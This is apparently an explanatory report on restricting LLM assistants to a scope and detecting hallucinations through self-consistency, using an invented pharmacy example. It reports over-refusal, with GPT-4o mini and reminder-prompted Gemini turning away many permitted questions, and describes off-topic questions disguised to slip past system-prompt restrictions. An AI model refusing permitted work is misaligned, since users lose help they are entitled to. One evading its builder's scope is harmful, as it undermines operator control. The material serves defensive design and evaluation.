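The pharmacy can list either what it permits or what it forbids. Off-subject questions are endless, so a list of forbidden topics always has gaps. In a project on scoping language models, published on the forum LessWrong, Delcourt, Baek and colleagues borrow the computer security principle of blocking everything by default and allowing only what the organisation's purpose requires. But an assistant restricted this way might turn away a customer who asks whether Pelzanol's packaging can be recycled, because nobody thought to list the question.

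### An instruction in the system prompt

The simplest way to apply a scope is to write it into the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's first message. The model then processes every question together with those instructions, and the builder doesn't need to add software or train the model further.

In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works. They wrote system prompts for 21 assistants, including one for a bank and one for a human-resources department. Each prompt set out the assistant's role, what it should and shouldn't do, rules for resisting manipulation, a fallback reply and some examples. They asked each assistant 50 questions on its subject and 3,351 unrelated exam questions. They asked each exam question once in plain form and once disguised by a language model to look as if it belonged to the assistant's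 subject. The table shows some of the English results.

| Model | On-topic questions accepted | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.8% | 97.6% | 92.7% |
| Qwen-3 235B | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |

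A careful prompt nearly always stopped the three strongest commercial models from answering undisguised off-topic questions. GPT-4o mini was almost as strict, but it also refused more than a third of the questions it was supposed to answer. Disguised questions got past most of the open models. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. But exam questions are an easy test because they are so unlike what a bank's customers ask. A question about a medicine that the pharmacy doesn't stock would be harder to classify as in or out of scope.

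After a model answers one off-topic question, it can become more likely to answer others. As the human-resources assistant, Llama 3.3 normally refused 99.6% of plain off-topic questions, but only 53.0% straight after it had answered a disguised one. Mistral 24B, another open model, still refused 99.3% of the plain questions after answering a disguised one, though it too became much worse at refusing disguised questions.

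Lei and colleagues partly fixed the problem by adding a reminder, after the user's question, to go back to the system prompt. With the reminder, Llama 3.3 refused 85.4% of disguised questions, up from 4.2%, and still accepted 98.3% of on-topic questions. But the same reminder made Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite far too strict: it accepted only 56.6% of on-topic questions, down from 96.7%. Builders therefore have to test such a reminder on the model they are using, with both on-topic and disguised questions.

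They also conclude that reasoning before answering makes models more likely to accept off-topic questions. The averages support this, but the direction of the effect varies between models. With reasoning, refusals of plain off-topic questions fell from 96.5% to 37.9% in Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model but rose from 81.9% to 99.5% in the 30-billion-parameter one.

Instructions alone can't guarantee that a system stays within its scope, however well the builder words them. The model reads the builder's rules and the user's message as one text, and it can end up following the user instead of the builder. Developers train models to give the builder's instructions priority, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. If an off-topic answer could do real damage, the builder needs a check outside the prompt.

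### A classifier in front of the model

A gate is a separate classifier that checks each question before it reaches the model. If the classifier labels a question off-topic, the software sends a fixed reply instead of passing the question to the model.

Builders of voice and banking assistants faced this problem before large language models became common. Their systems matched each request to one of a fixed set of intents, such as checking a balance or transferring money, and a request that fitted none of them could still trigger the nearest one. To test for this, Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, paid crowd workers to write short requests. They collected 22,500 that matched one of 150 intents and 1,200 that matched none, such as "how are my sports teams doing". Out-of-scope requests were hard to collect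 because about three in ten of those the workers wrote matched an intent after all.

Larson and colleagues tried three methods of detecting the out-of-scope requests. The first treated "out of scope" as a 151st intent with its own training examples. The second rejected a request when the classifier's top probability fell below a threshold, and the third used one classifier to decide whether the request was in scope and another to choose the intent. With either of the first two methods, BERT, a language model from Google that they fine-tuned for the task, chose the right intent for about 96% of in-scope requests. It detected only 40% of out-of-scope requests with the 151st intent and 52% with the threshold. Increasing the number of out-of-scope training examples from 100 to 250 raised the detection rate with the 151st intent to 59%, and no system in the study exceeded 66%.

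Rodrigues and Vas (2026), in *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, repeated the test with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. They gave it the list of intents and the option to reply that none applied, but no training examples. It recognised 85.6% of out-of-scope requests, compared with 58.1% for RoBERTa, a successor to BERT that they fine-tuned on the full training data.

The published scores imply that Haiku also wrongly rejected more in-scope requests, about 158 of 4,500 compared with about 11 for RoBERTa. Some of Haiku's advantage may therefore come from rejecting more requests overall, and a builder could get part of that advantage by adjusting RoBERTa to reject more. Haiku was less accurate on in-scope requests, choosing the right intent for 89.2% of them compared with 96.0% for RoBERTa. It was also slower, typically taking about a second per request compared with 2.4 milliseconds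 for RoBERTa.

The language model has a clearer advantage when the scope changes. Rodrigues and Vas divided the 150 intents between two imaginary apps and trained RoBERTa on the first. It scored 96.8% on that app and 0% on the second, because it could only produce the labels it had learned. Haiku scored about 94% on both when given the right list of intents.

A trained gate can be more flexible if it takes the scope as input along with the question. *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (2024) describes a classifier trained on pairs of system prompts and user questions to predict whether the question fits the prompt. A language model generates the pairs, so the builder can train the gate before launch. *Fence* (2026) also uses synthetic data, but to train small models for one particular use, and reports better results than with simple prompts to a large model.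 Its off-topic check covers the reply as well as the question, which helps when an on-topic question leads to an off-topic answer. With either approach, real customers may still stray from the subject in ways the synthetic questions didn't cover.

### Questions unlike the examples

A builder who can't foresee the off-topic questions can describe the permitted ones and have the system reject any question that is very different from them. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection because it detects inputs that differ from the training data.

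Xu, Kang and Lü (2026), in *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding*, give a recent version. A small model turns each question into an embedding, here a list of 384 numbers, so that questions with similar meanings get similar lists. Their gate then works in four steps:

1. Embed the example questions for each intent and divide them into two clusters, since people ask for the same thing in different ways.
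2. Give each cluster a radius *r* = *μ* + *λσ*, where *μ* is the average distance of its examples from the centre, *σ* is the standard deviation of those distances, and *λ* sets the margin.
3. Embed the new question and divide its distance from each centre by that cluster's radius.
4. Accept the question if the smallest of these ratios is 1 or less, and reject it otherwise.

A question at distance 8 from the centre of a cluster with radius 10 has a ratio of 0.8, so the gate accepts it. The gate rejects a question at distance 13 from the same centre unless another cluster is close by. A larger *λ* admits more unusual questions, including more off-topic ones.

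The method can miss differences that matter to the builder but hardly change the embedding. "How much Pelzanol can I give my cat?" would probably lie close to the same question about a child, though the leaflet covers only people. An in-scope question full of slang or spelling mistakes might lie outside every cluster.

To test the gate, Xu and colleagues hid some of a dataset's intents during training and treated them as out of scope. On the data from Larson and colleagues, the F1 score for detecting hidden intents was 95.0 when training included a quarter of the intents and 87.1 when it included three quarters. Xu and colleagues attribute the decline to the greater overlap between known and unknown intents when more are known.

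Some of the decline, however, may come from how F1 is calculated. F1 tends to rise with the share of out-of-scope questions in the test, and that share shrinks as the gate learns more intents. A gate that always caught 90% of out-of-scope questions and wrongly blocked 5% of in-scope ones would have an F1 of about 94 if three quarters of the questions were out of scope, and 88 if only a quarter were.

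The full system, which adds classifiers behind the gate, handled in-scope requests less well. With three quarters of the intents known, its average F1 on those intents was 66.3, against 88.4 for an older method. Xu and colleagues attribute the low score to the later classifiers, but the score would also fall if the gate rejected in-scope requests.

### Narrowing the model itself

Builders can also change the model so that it declines off-topic requests without a separate gate. Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, compared several ways of doing this, along with a probe:

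- **Supervised fine-tuning** trains the model on normal answers to permitted requests and on "I cannot answer that" for the others.
- **Preference training** shows the model a preferred and a rejected reply to each request.
- **Circuit breakers** alter the model's activations on off-topic requests so much that it can no longer write a sensible reply.
- **A probe** leaves the model unchanged and uses its activations to accept or reject the request.

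One experiment tested methods for making Mistral 7B, a small open model, accept a group of tasks that included summarising texts and judging the tone of reviews. Mathematics and programming tasks served as examples of what to reject. The experiment then tested the model on kinds of request that appeared in neither group, such as general questions and recipes. Every method also used a system prompt that stated the scope.

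| Method | Permitted requests rejected | Mathematics and programming rejected | New kinds of off-topic request rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt alone | 10% | 70% | 42% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1% | 95% | 28% |
| Preference training | 1% | 100% | 54% |
| Circuit breakers | 10% | 100% | 79% |
| Fine-tuning, then circuit breakers | 7% | 100% | 54% |
| Probe | 19% | 100% | 91% |

Fine-tuning worked well on the kinds of request it had covered, but on new kinds it did worse than the prompt alone. The model had apparently learned to reject only mathematics and programming, rather than everything outside its scope. Fine-tuning also raised the average score on permitted tasks from 0.25 to 0.46. In other experiments, it worked much better as Yunis and colleagues added more varied examples of off-topic requests.

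The probe caught most of the new requests but rejected nearly a fifth of the permitted ones. When the researchers swapped the two groups, making mathematics and programming the permitted tasks, it wrongly rejected only 4% of permitted requests. A builder can't assume that a probe's error rate on one product will hold for the next.

In one example, a model with circuit breakers responded to an off-topic request by repeating "words TV", gibberish that the software would have to recognise and replace with a proper reply. The circuit breakers' settings were also hard to tune. They held up better than most methods when Yunis and colleagues tried to get round the scope, but no method came close to stopping every attempt. The advice to practitioners is to begin with fine-tuning and a probe unless their examples of off-topic requests lack variety. These results come from models that are now old and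 have at most 8 billion parameters.

Delcourt and colleagues found a similar pattern in two even smaller models, Llama 3.2 with 1 and 3 billion parameters. They treated exam questions in science, technology, engineering and mathematics as in scope and other subjects as out of scope. Prompts were largely ineffective and often made the models worse at the permitted questions. Classifiers using the models' activations distinguished in-scope from out-of-scope questions with more than 90% accuracy at the best layers. The team acknowledges that the experiment was too small to show how far the results generalise.

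Fine-tuning in that project modestly lowered the models' accuracy on out-of-scope subjects. Lower accuracy alone does not serve the purpose of declining, because a model that has become worse at history but still answers history questions will give more wrong answers.

### Permitted outputs and tools

The strictest approach is to limit the system to a fixed set of actions. An assistant that can only choose among 150 prepared actions can't write a poem or comment on an election. It can still choose the wrong action, as in an example from Larson and colleagues, where a personal finance assistant mistakes an off-topic question for one it handles and gives an unrelated reply. The set therefore needs a "none of these" option, and the builder still needs a way to detect when that option applies.

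A builder can restrict a language model's tools, the functions it uses to act on other software. If the pharmacy gives its assistant no tool for issuing refunds, the assistant can't issue one, whatever a customer types. It could still write "I have refunded your order", because restricting its tools doesn't restrict what it writes. The pharmacy could restrict that too by allowing only direct quotations from leaflets. That would rule out invented side effects, but the assistant might quote the wrong passage, and it could no longer calculate a dose for the girl who weighs 18 kilograms.

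*Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) uses a language model to check whether AI agents kept to their permitted tools. The score runs from 0 to 1, with 0.3 for calling all the tools the task required, 0.3 for avoiding all others, 0.2 for staying within the permitted resources and 0.2 for not repeating calls needlessly. An agent that gets no credit for avoiding other tools can still score 0.7. This scoring may be acceptable for comparing agents, but a builder who wants a firm limit should have the software block forbidden calls.

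### A gate for a thousand questions

Suppose customers send the pharmacy's assistant 1,000 questions, and 100 of them are out of scope. If a gate blocks 90% of those and 5% of the other 900, it correctly declines 90 questions, wrongly declines 45 and lets 10 out-of-scope questions through. A third of the 135 questions it declines are therefore ones the assistant should have answered.

The 5% error rate causes so many wrong rejections because it applies to nine times as many questions as the 90% success rate. If only 20 of the 1,000 questions were off the subject, the same gate would correctly reject 18 of them and wrongly reject 49 good ones.

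The gate in the original example prevents 90 off-subject answers but also blocks 45 good questions. It is worthwhile if an off-subject answer does more than half as much harm as blocking a good question. That is probably true when customers ask a pharmacy's assistant for legal advice, but it may not be true of advice about coffee machines.

Applying error rates from the earlier tests to the same 1,000 questions shows how widely the results can vary. The tests used different questions, so the rows are not a ranking of the methods.

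| Gate or method | Off-subject questions caught, of 100 | Off-subject questions let through | Good questions lost, of 900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pharmacy's invented gate | 90 | 10 | 45 |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa, Rodrigues and Vas | 58 | 42 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Rodrigues and Vas | 86 | 14 | 32 |
| Probe on Mistral 7B, Yunis and colleagues | 91 | 9 | 171 |
| GPT-5 with a system prompt, plain questions, Lei and colleagues | 98 | 2 | 9 |

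The invented gate and the probe let through almost the same number of off-subject questions, but the probe blocks nearly four times as many good ones. A builder who measures only how many off-subject questions a gate catches will miss this difference. A second gate would catch more off-subject questions but usually block more good ones as well.

### On the subject but beyond competence

A topic gate doesn't measure competence, as the gelatin question showed. Suppose the leaflets can't answer 100 of the 900 on-subject questions. The gate should pass about 95 of those, nearly ten times the number of off-subject questions it wrongly passes. To handle those 95, the builder needs further checks, starting with whether the leaflets contain an answer.

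A scope can also cover abilities, for example by stating that the assistant can't see customers' prescriptions. The assistant should then say so no matter how a customer asks. A builder can test this self-boundary consistency by asking about the same ability in different words, placing the question in a misleading context, or asking a question that assumes an ability the model lacks. For instance, a model that has said it can't browse the internet shouldn't offer to look up today's news when the user rephrases the request.

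An informal trial of such a test covered three small open models, with 1.1 to 3.8 billion parameters. Their average scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.68 out of 1, and all three made inconsistent claims about what they could do. A larger model did the grading, and only a sample of its scores was checked by hand, so the trial suggests that the test is practical but is weaker evidence that commercial assistants have the same problem. A model could also be consistently wrong, for example by claiming every time that it can see a customer's prescriptions when it can't, so the builder has to compare its claims with the tools and records that the software actually gives it.

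## How can a system find contradictions in its own answers?

The gelatin question passes the pharmacy's topic gate even though the leaflets don't contain the answer, so the assistant needs another way to catch a guess. One way is to ask the model the same question several times and compare the answers, as conformal abstention does. This check requires neither documents nor access to the model's activations. A model that has learned a fact well will repeat it nearly every time. If the model is guessing, several tokens have similar probabilities at the point where the detail belongs, so it may answer "pigs" in one run, "cows" in the next and "fish" in a third.

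A model contradicts itself when it makes two statements that cannot both be true. If a question has only one correct answer, a contradiction proves that at least one of the model's answers is wrong, and software can detect this without knowing the correct answer. Agreement proves much less, because ten identical answers may all be wrong. The check is therefore less useful when models often repeat their errors.

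### SelfCheckGPT

Potsawee Manakul, Adian Liusie and Mark Gales introduced SelfCheckGPT in 2023 as a check for models whose inner workings outsiders can't inspect. It works on longer answers, sentence by sentence:

1. The model writes its main answer, and then answers the same prompt again, for example 20 times, with some randomness.
2. The software splits the main answer into sentences.
3. It compares each sentence with each of the extra answers. In one version, an entailment model, which judges whether one text implies, contradicts or is neutral towards another, estimates the probability of a contradiction.
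4. The average of these probabilities is the sentence's score. A high score suggests that the model invented the content.

Suppose the pharmacy's assistant writes two sentences, one stating that Pelzanol is an antihistamine and the other that it went on sale in 2018. If almost all the extra answers describe it as an antihistamine but they give different years, the first sentence might score 0.03 and the second 0.6. The assistant can keep the first sentence and leave out the second, so the check supports partial answers as well as full abstention.

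### Semantic entropy

Comparing answers word by word would exaggerate disagreement, since "pigs", "It's porcine" and "The gelatin comes from pigs" mean the same thing. Semantic entropy, which Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2024 after earlier work in 2023, compares meanings instead. The software collects several answers to one question and sorts them into clusters by meaning. It puts two answers in the same cluster only if an entailment model finds that each implies the other.

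Two answers belong in the same cluster only if each implies the other, because one may be more specific. For example, "pigs raised in Denmark" implies "pigs" but not the reverse, so the two belong in different clusters.

If *p*ₖ is the share of answers in cluster *k*, the semantic entropy is

SE = −Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ.

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. Suppose the model answers the gelatin question ten times, and five answers mean pigs, three mean cows and two mean fish. The shares are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the entropy is 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 = 1.03 nats. If all ten answers agree, the single share is 1 and the entropy is 0. If all ten differ in meaning, the entropy reaches its maximum of ln 10, or 2.30 nats. The system declines when the entropy is above a threshold chosen on a calibration set.

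When token probabilities are available, the software can weight each answer by its probability instead of counting answers equally, which can change the result a good deal. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) gives an example in which a model was asked ten times which oil producer is a close ally of the United States. It answered Saudi Arabia five times, and Russia, Iran, Kuwait, Qatar and Iraq once each. Counting the answers gives an entropy of 1.50 nats. Weighting them by probability raises Saudi Arabia's share to 89% and lowers the entropy to 0.52 nats.

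Much of that drop comes from counting the high probability of "Saudi Arabia" again each time the answer appeared. If each distinct answer counted once, Saudi Arabia's share would be 61% and the entropy would be 1.24 nats. A threshold chosen for one version therefore won't suit another.

The question also has more than one defensible answer, since Kuwait could count as a close ally too. High entropy may mean that the question is ambiguous rather than that the model lacks the knowledge to answer it. In that case, a clarifying question would help the user more than "I don't know".

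### Results on newer models

SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy are now standard baselines for other detectors. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested both alongside 14 other methods on 17 datasets, using the same five extra answers for every method that needed them. The table gives the average AUROC on eight question-answering datasets for two of the models tested.

| Method | What it uses | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 14B |
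|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | the model's own rating | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| SelfCheckGPT, entailment version | extra answers | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | extra answers and their probabilities | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Perplexity | how improbable the words of one answer were | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Self-evaluation | probability of "False" when the model judges its answer | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| SAPLMA | a trained probe on the activations | 0.81 | 0.74 |

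On these questions, the probability of a single answer separated right answers from wrong ones better than either method that compares several answers. The probe did best on Llama, but it had an advantage because it was trained on labelled examples from the same datasets. Agreement between answers was more useful for some other tasks. On mathematics problems, SelfCheckGPT reached 0.81 with Llama 3.1 8B. On summaries, no method scored above 0.68 with that model. The models are small, and another language model labelled the answers as right or wrong, so the figures are more useful for comparing methods than for predicting how well a large commercial system would do.

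Larger models present a different difficulty. In *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues at the bank BNY tested GPT-5.4 and other models on seven datasets, usually with ten answers to each question. The table shows the AUROC of three methods for detecting GPT-5.4's errors. Graded entropy uses the degree of similarity between answers instead of sorting them into clusters. TopK combines the model's average uncertainty about its tokens with how much its confidence varies between answers.

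| Dataset | Semantic entropy | Graded entropy | TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Summaries of financial texts | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Handwritten cheques | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Finance and law knowledge | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Long regulatory filings | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| AmbigQA (ambiguous questions) | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| HotpotQA (facts from several texts) | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.71 |

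Semantic entropy was no better than chance on four of the seven datasets because the answers to a question often formed a single cluster even when they were wrong. A single cluster has an entropy of 0, the same as for a set of correct answers. Across the models in the study, the answers formed a single cluster for 39% of the questions that led to hallucinations on AmbigQA and 99% of those on the financial summaries.

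Some of those single clusters probably contained answers that really differed. Pawar and colleagues clustered answers by the similarity of their embeddings rather than with an entailment model, and two summaries that differ in one figure can have very similar embeddings. Graded entropy scored 0.75 on the financial summaries, where ordinary semantic entropy scored 0.49, so the answers must have varied in ways that the clustering missed. The result is therefore a warning about this kind of clustering as well as about repeated errors. The datasets are also small, with 30 to 200 questions each, and on each the leading method's margin over at least one other method could be due to chance.

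### Two answers and a judgement

Kalai and colleagues tried a much simpler check on four commercial models and all 4,326 questions in SimpleQA. Each model answered each question twice, independently. The software then gave the model the question and both answers, and asked whether the two answers were consistent. The system returned the first answer if the model judged them consistent, and "I don't know" otherwise.

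The table shows the results when the prompt contained no information about scoring. The published figures are the share of correct answers and the score with a penalty of 1 per error. Subtracting the second from the first gives the share of wrong answers, and the remaining questions were declined.

| Model | Correct / wrong / declined, one answer | Correct / wrong / declined, with the check |
|---|---|---|
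| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% / 28% / 1% | 61% / 9% / 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% / 44% / 7% | 42% / 14% / 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% / 47% / 4% | 36% / 15% / 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% / 30% / 33% | 34% / 20% / 46% |

For GPT-5, the check lowered accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42 but raised the score with a penalty of 1 point per error from 0.05 to 0.28. It removed about 30 wrong answers per hundred questions and lost 7 correct ones, so it improved the score at any penalty above 7/30, or about 0.23 points per error. Gemini 3 Pro lost the most correct answers for each wrong answer removed, but the check still improved its score at penalties above about 0.53. A benchmark that counts only correct answers would score all of these models lower with the check, which is the incentive problem that Kalai and colleagues set out to demonstrate.

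They then repeated the test with an open rubric. When errors carried no penalty, the models had to answer, so the second step chose the better of the two answers instead of declining.

| Model | No penalty: one answer | No penalty: with the check | Penalty of 1: one answer | Penalty of 1: with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
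| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check raised every score in this version, including at penalties of 3 and 9. It also compares well with just telling the model about the penalty. At a penalty of 1, GPT-5 scored 0.18 when the prompt stated the penalty and 0.28 when the prompt didn't mention it but the software applied the check. Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored about equally with either approach.

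Many errors passed the check. With it, GPT-5 answered 56% of the questions and got 14% of all questions wrong, so a quarter of its answers were false even though it had judged them consistent with a second attempt. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 54% and got 20% of all questions wrong, so 37% of its answers were false. With a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer, the figures for the ordinary prompt imply that Opus would score about −0.26 with the check, which is worse than declining every question.

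Kalai and colleagues chose the method for its simplicity, did not tune it, and say that more effective techniques exist. All four companies have since released newer models. The notes to the published code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations"*, list GPT-5.2 where the *Nature* article lists GPT-5, so it is unclear exactly which version produced the GPT-5 figures.

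### Contradictions within one text

A model has many chances to contradict itself in a long answer. One paragraph of a leaflet summary might tell the customer to take Pelzanol with food, and another might say to take it on an empty stomach. Software can look for such conflicts by running an entailment model on every pair of sentences, or 190 pairs for a 20-sentence text.

Most invented details appear only once in a text, however, so there is nothing for them to conflict with. In *Self-contradictory Hallucinations of Large Language Models*, Mündler, He and colleagues (2023) address this by having the model write each sentence again. They give the model the preceding text and the subject of the next sentence, and prompt it for a new version. They use another prompt to check whether the two versions contradict each other. If they do, the model rewrites the passage to remove the conflicting detail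 while keeping the rest.

One method has the model regenerate one sentence at a time from the same preceding text, then checks whether the two versions contradict each other. About 18% of the sentences ChatGPT wrote in descriptions of people, places and other subjects had such contradictions. The detector, also based on ChatGPT, reached an F1 score of about 80%. A reader of the finished text would not see most of these contradictions, because they are between what the model wrote and what it could equally well have written. SelfCheckGPT also compares a model's text with alternatives it could have written, but the versions in this method are easier to compare because they share the same preceding text.

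Checking sentences in pairs can't find every conflict. Suppose a summary says that each dose of Pelzanol syrup is 10 ml, that a patient may take at most four doses a day, and that the daily maximum is 50 ml. Any two of these statements could be true together, but all three can't be.

### Logically related beliefs

A model can also contradict itself across different questions. Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, who introduced the method ConCoRD in 2022, give the example of a model that says a sparrow is a bird and that birds have feet, but denies that a sparrow has feet. The model might give the same answer each time one of these questions is repeated, so a system has to ask related questions to find the contradiction.

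BeliefBank, a 2021 system by Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, stores a model's yes-or-no answers and its confidence in each, along with a list of constraints prepared in advance, such as "every bird has wings." ConCoRD instead uses an entailment model to estimate which answers support or contradict one another. Both systems then pass the answers and constraints to a solver, a program that looks for the set of answers with the lowest total penalty. The solver adds a penalty for each constraint broken and each answer changed, and the penalty for changing an answer is larger when the model was more confident in it.

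For an invented example, suppose the model gives a probability of 0.9 to "Pelzanol capsules contain gelatin" and 0.7 to "Pelzanol capsules are suitable for vegans". An entailment model reports that these can't both be true, and the builder gives that constraint a weight of 3. If the penalty for changing an answer is the logarithm of its odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the solver has four options:

| Option | Penalty |
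|---|---|
| Keep both statements and break the constraint | 3.00 |
| Reject "suitable for vegans" | 0.85 |
| Reject "contain gelatin" | 2.20 |
| Reject both | 3.04 |

The solver rejects the vegan claim because that gives the lowest penalty. Twenty statements would have about a million combinations, but the solver's search method avoids trying each one. This kind of problem is called weighted MaxSAT.

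Both teams reported that the procedure made answers more accurate and more consistent. BeliefBank also places relevant stored beliefs in the prompt for later questions, which makes new contradictions less likely. But when two statements conflict, the solver keeps the one the model is more confident in, which may be the false one. If the model had given the vegan claim a probability of 0.95, changing it would have carried a penalty of 2.94, so the solver would have rejected the gelatin claim instead, even though the leaflet lists gelatin.

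These systems choose an answer even when an assistant might do better to decline. A builder could adapt them to compare the best option with the next best and decline when the two are close. In the example, 0.85 and 2.20 are far enough apart to favour one repair. If the values were 2.10 and 2.20, the model's beliefs would barely favour either side, and the assistant should send the customer to a pharmacist.

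### Errors that repeat

Asking a model the same question again works best when its wrong answers vary. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of answering correctly and a 1% chance of giving each of 60 wrong answers. Two attempts agree on the correct answer 16% of the time and on a wrong answer only 0.6% of the time, so when they agree, they are right about 96% of the time. If one wrong answer also has a 40% chance, two attempts agree on it as often as on the correct answer, so when they agree, they are right only about half the time.

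Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied the extreme case, in which the model gives the same wrong answer every time. They took each model's most probable answer and 15 more sampled with some randomness, and called an error consistent if an entailment model classified all 16 answers as equivalent. Across nine Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many consistent ones, or slightly more. Consistent errors therefore make up a growing share of mistakes as models improve.

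The paper tested whether existing methods could detect these errors, using two test sets for each model. Both sets mixed correct answers with errors, which were consistent in one set and inconsistent in the other. The table gives the range of AUROC across four models and two sets of questions, one on trivia and one on science.

| Method | Inconsistent errors | Consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
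| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Model's judgement that its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe trained on the same question set | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Semantic entropy performed at or below chance in detecting consistent errors because it measures how much a system's answers to the same question vary in meaning. A consistent error gets an entropy of about 0, the lowest possible score. Some correct answers vary a little and score higher, so the method ranks the consistent errors as safer than those correct answers.

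The probe lost less accuracy, so the activations contain some sign of a consistent error. The probe has to learn that sign from labelled examples, and it did worse when Tan and colleagues trained it on one set of questions and tested it on the other. They also used a fairly low level of randomness, which makes models' answers vary less. More randomness would presumably make some of the consistent errors vary, but it would also make correct answers less stable.

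The two-response experiment gives a rough idea of how often commercial models repeat their errors. About a third of the wrong answers from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4 passed the check, as did two thirds of those from Claude Opus 4.5. These figures overstate the share of errors that a model would repeat every time, because two attempts are a much weaker test than 16 and some pairs may have passed only because the model missed a contradiction.

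### Changing the wording

Asking the same question in other words can expose an answer that depends on the wording. Liang, a doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania, describes a model that solves a mathematics problem but gets it wrong after someone rewords it without changing its meaning. The pharmacy's software could ask both "Is the gelatin from pigs or cows?" and "Which animal does the gelatin come from?" If the wording of the first question suggested its answer, the second answer may differ.

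*Inv-Entropy* (2025) also varies the input. It systematically alters the question and measures the diversity of the questions that could have led to a given answer. It reports better experimental results than earlier methods that compare the meanings of answers.

Rewording a question does not catch every consistent error. If a model has learned a common misconception from its training text, it should repeat it in response to any faithful paraphrase. A careless paraphrase may also change the question, and then two different answers can both be correct. "How much syrup can I give my daughter?" and "What is the maximum dose for a child?" look similar, but only the first question's answer depends on the daughter's weight.

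### Consulting a second model

Different models often repeat different errors. Tan and colleagues found that on questions where the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 made a consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error in only 9.6% of cases. A system that asks a second model and declines when the two disagree should therefore catch many errors that it would miss by asking the same model repeatedly. It will also decline some questions that the first model answered correctly because the second model got them wrong.

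They tested a less direct method, in which a second model reads the question and the first model's answer, and a probe examines the second model's activations. The final error score is (1 − *λ*) times the first model's probe score plus *λ* times the second's, with *λ* chosen on validation data. On consistent errors, the combined score reached an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.93, compared with 0.75 to 0.86 for the first model's probe alone.

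The choice of second model affected the gain. For answers by the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to science questions, a probe on that model alone scored 0.825. Adding a 3-billion-parameter Llama model raised the score to 0.845, and adding Llama 3.1 70B instead raised it to 0.879. The small Llama alone was slightly worse than the 7-billion-parameter Qwen, so it must have contributed something that Qwen lacked. With a 72-billion-parameter Qwen as the second model, the best *λ* was 1, which means the first model's activations added nothing.

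This version requires labelled answers and access to the second model's activations. A 2026 method by Hamidieh and colleagues combines the usual measure of disagreement among one model's own answers with a measure of disagreement between models. In tests on ten tasks, it identified unreliable answers better than either measure alone, according to MIT News. It often needed fewer queries than measuring disagreement among one model's answers.

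Two models may still share an error, because most developers train on much of the same public text and both models can learn the same widespread misconception. The 9.6% figure comes from one pair of models, so a builder who relies on a second model should measure how often the two share errors on the product's own questions.

### Disturbing the probabilities

Vipulanandan and colleagues at the University of Miami look for instability in the probabilities of a model's answers. They ask the model the same question several times, ten in the oil example, and record the probability of each answer. They then treat these probabilities mathematically as a quantum system and use perturbation theory to calculate how strongly each would respond to a small disturbance. They consider a probability unreliable if its response is large.

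The method next adjusts the probabilities, pulling unreliable ones towards greater uncertainty and keeping stable ones near their original values. Finally, it clusters the answers by mutual entailment and calculates a variant of semantic entropy, −ln Σ *p*ₖ². This is 0.97 nats for clusters of 5, 3 and 2 answers, and again 0 when all the answers agree.

In the oil example, the adjustment lowers Saudi Arabia's share from 88.8% to 85.9% and raises this entropy from 0.23 to 0.30 nats. The paper describes the change as raising Saudi Arabia's probability, which contradicts its own figures.

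The team ran 116 experiments with eight open models, three question-answering datasets and one set of mathematics problems. In most pairings, the method beat the alternatives, including ordinary semantic entropy and a classifier trained on labelled answers. It also stayed ahead when the researchers compressed the models to save memory. The team mainly reports win rates, which show how often one method beat another but not by how much. None of the models has more than 13 billion parameters, and the researchers warn that larger ones may behave differently. The method also needs token probabilities, which not every commercial service provides.

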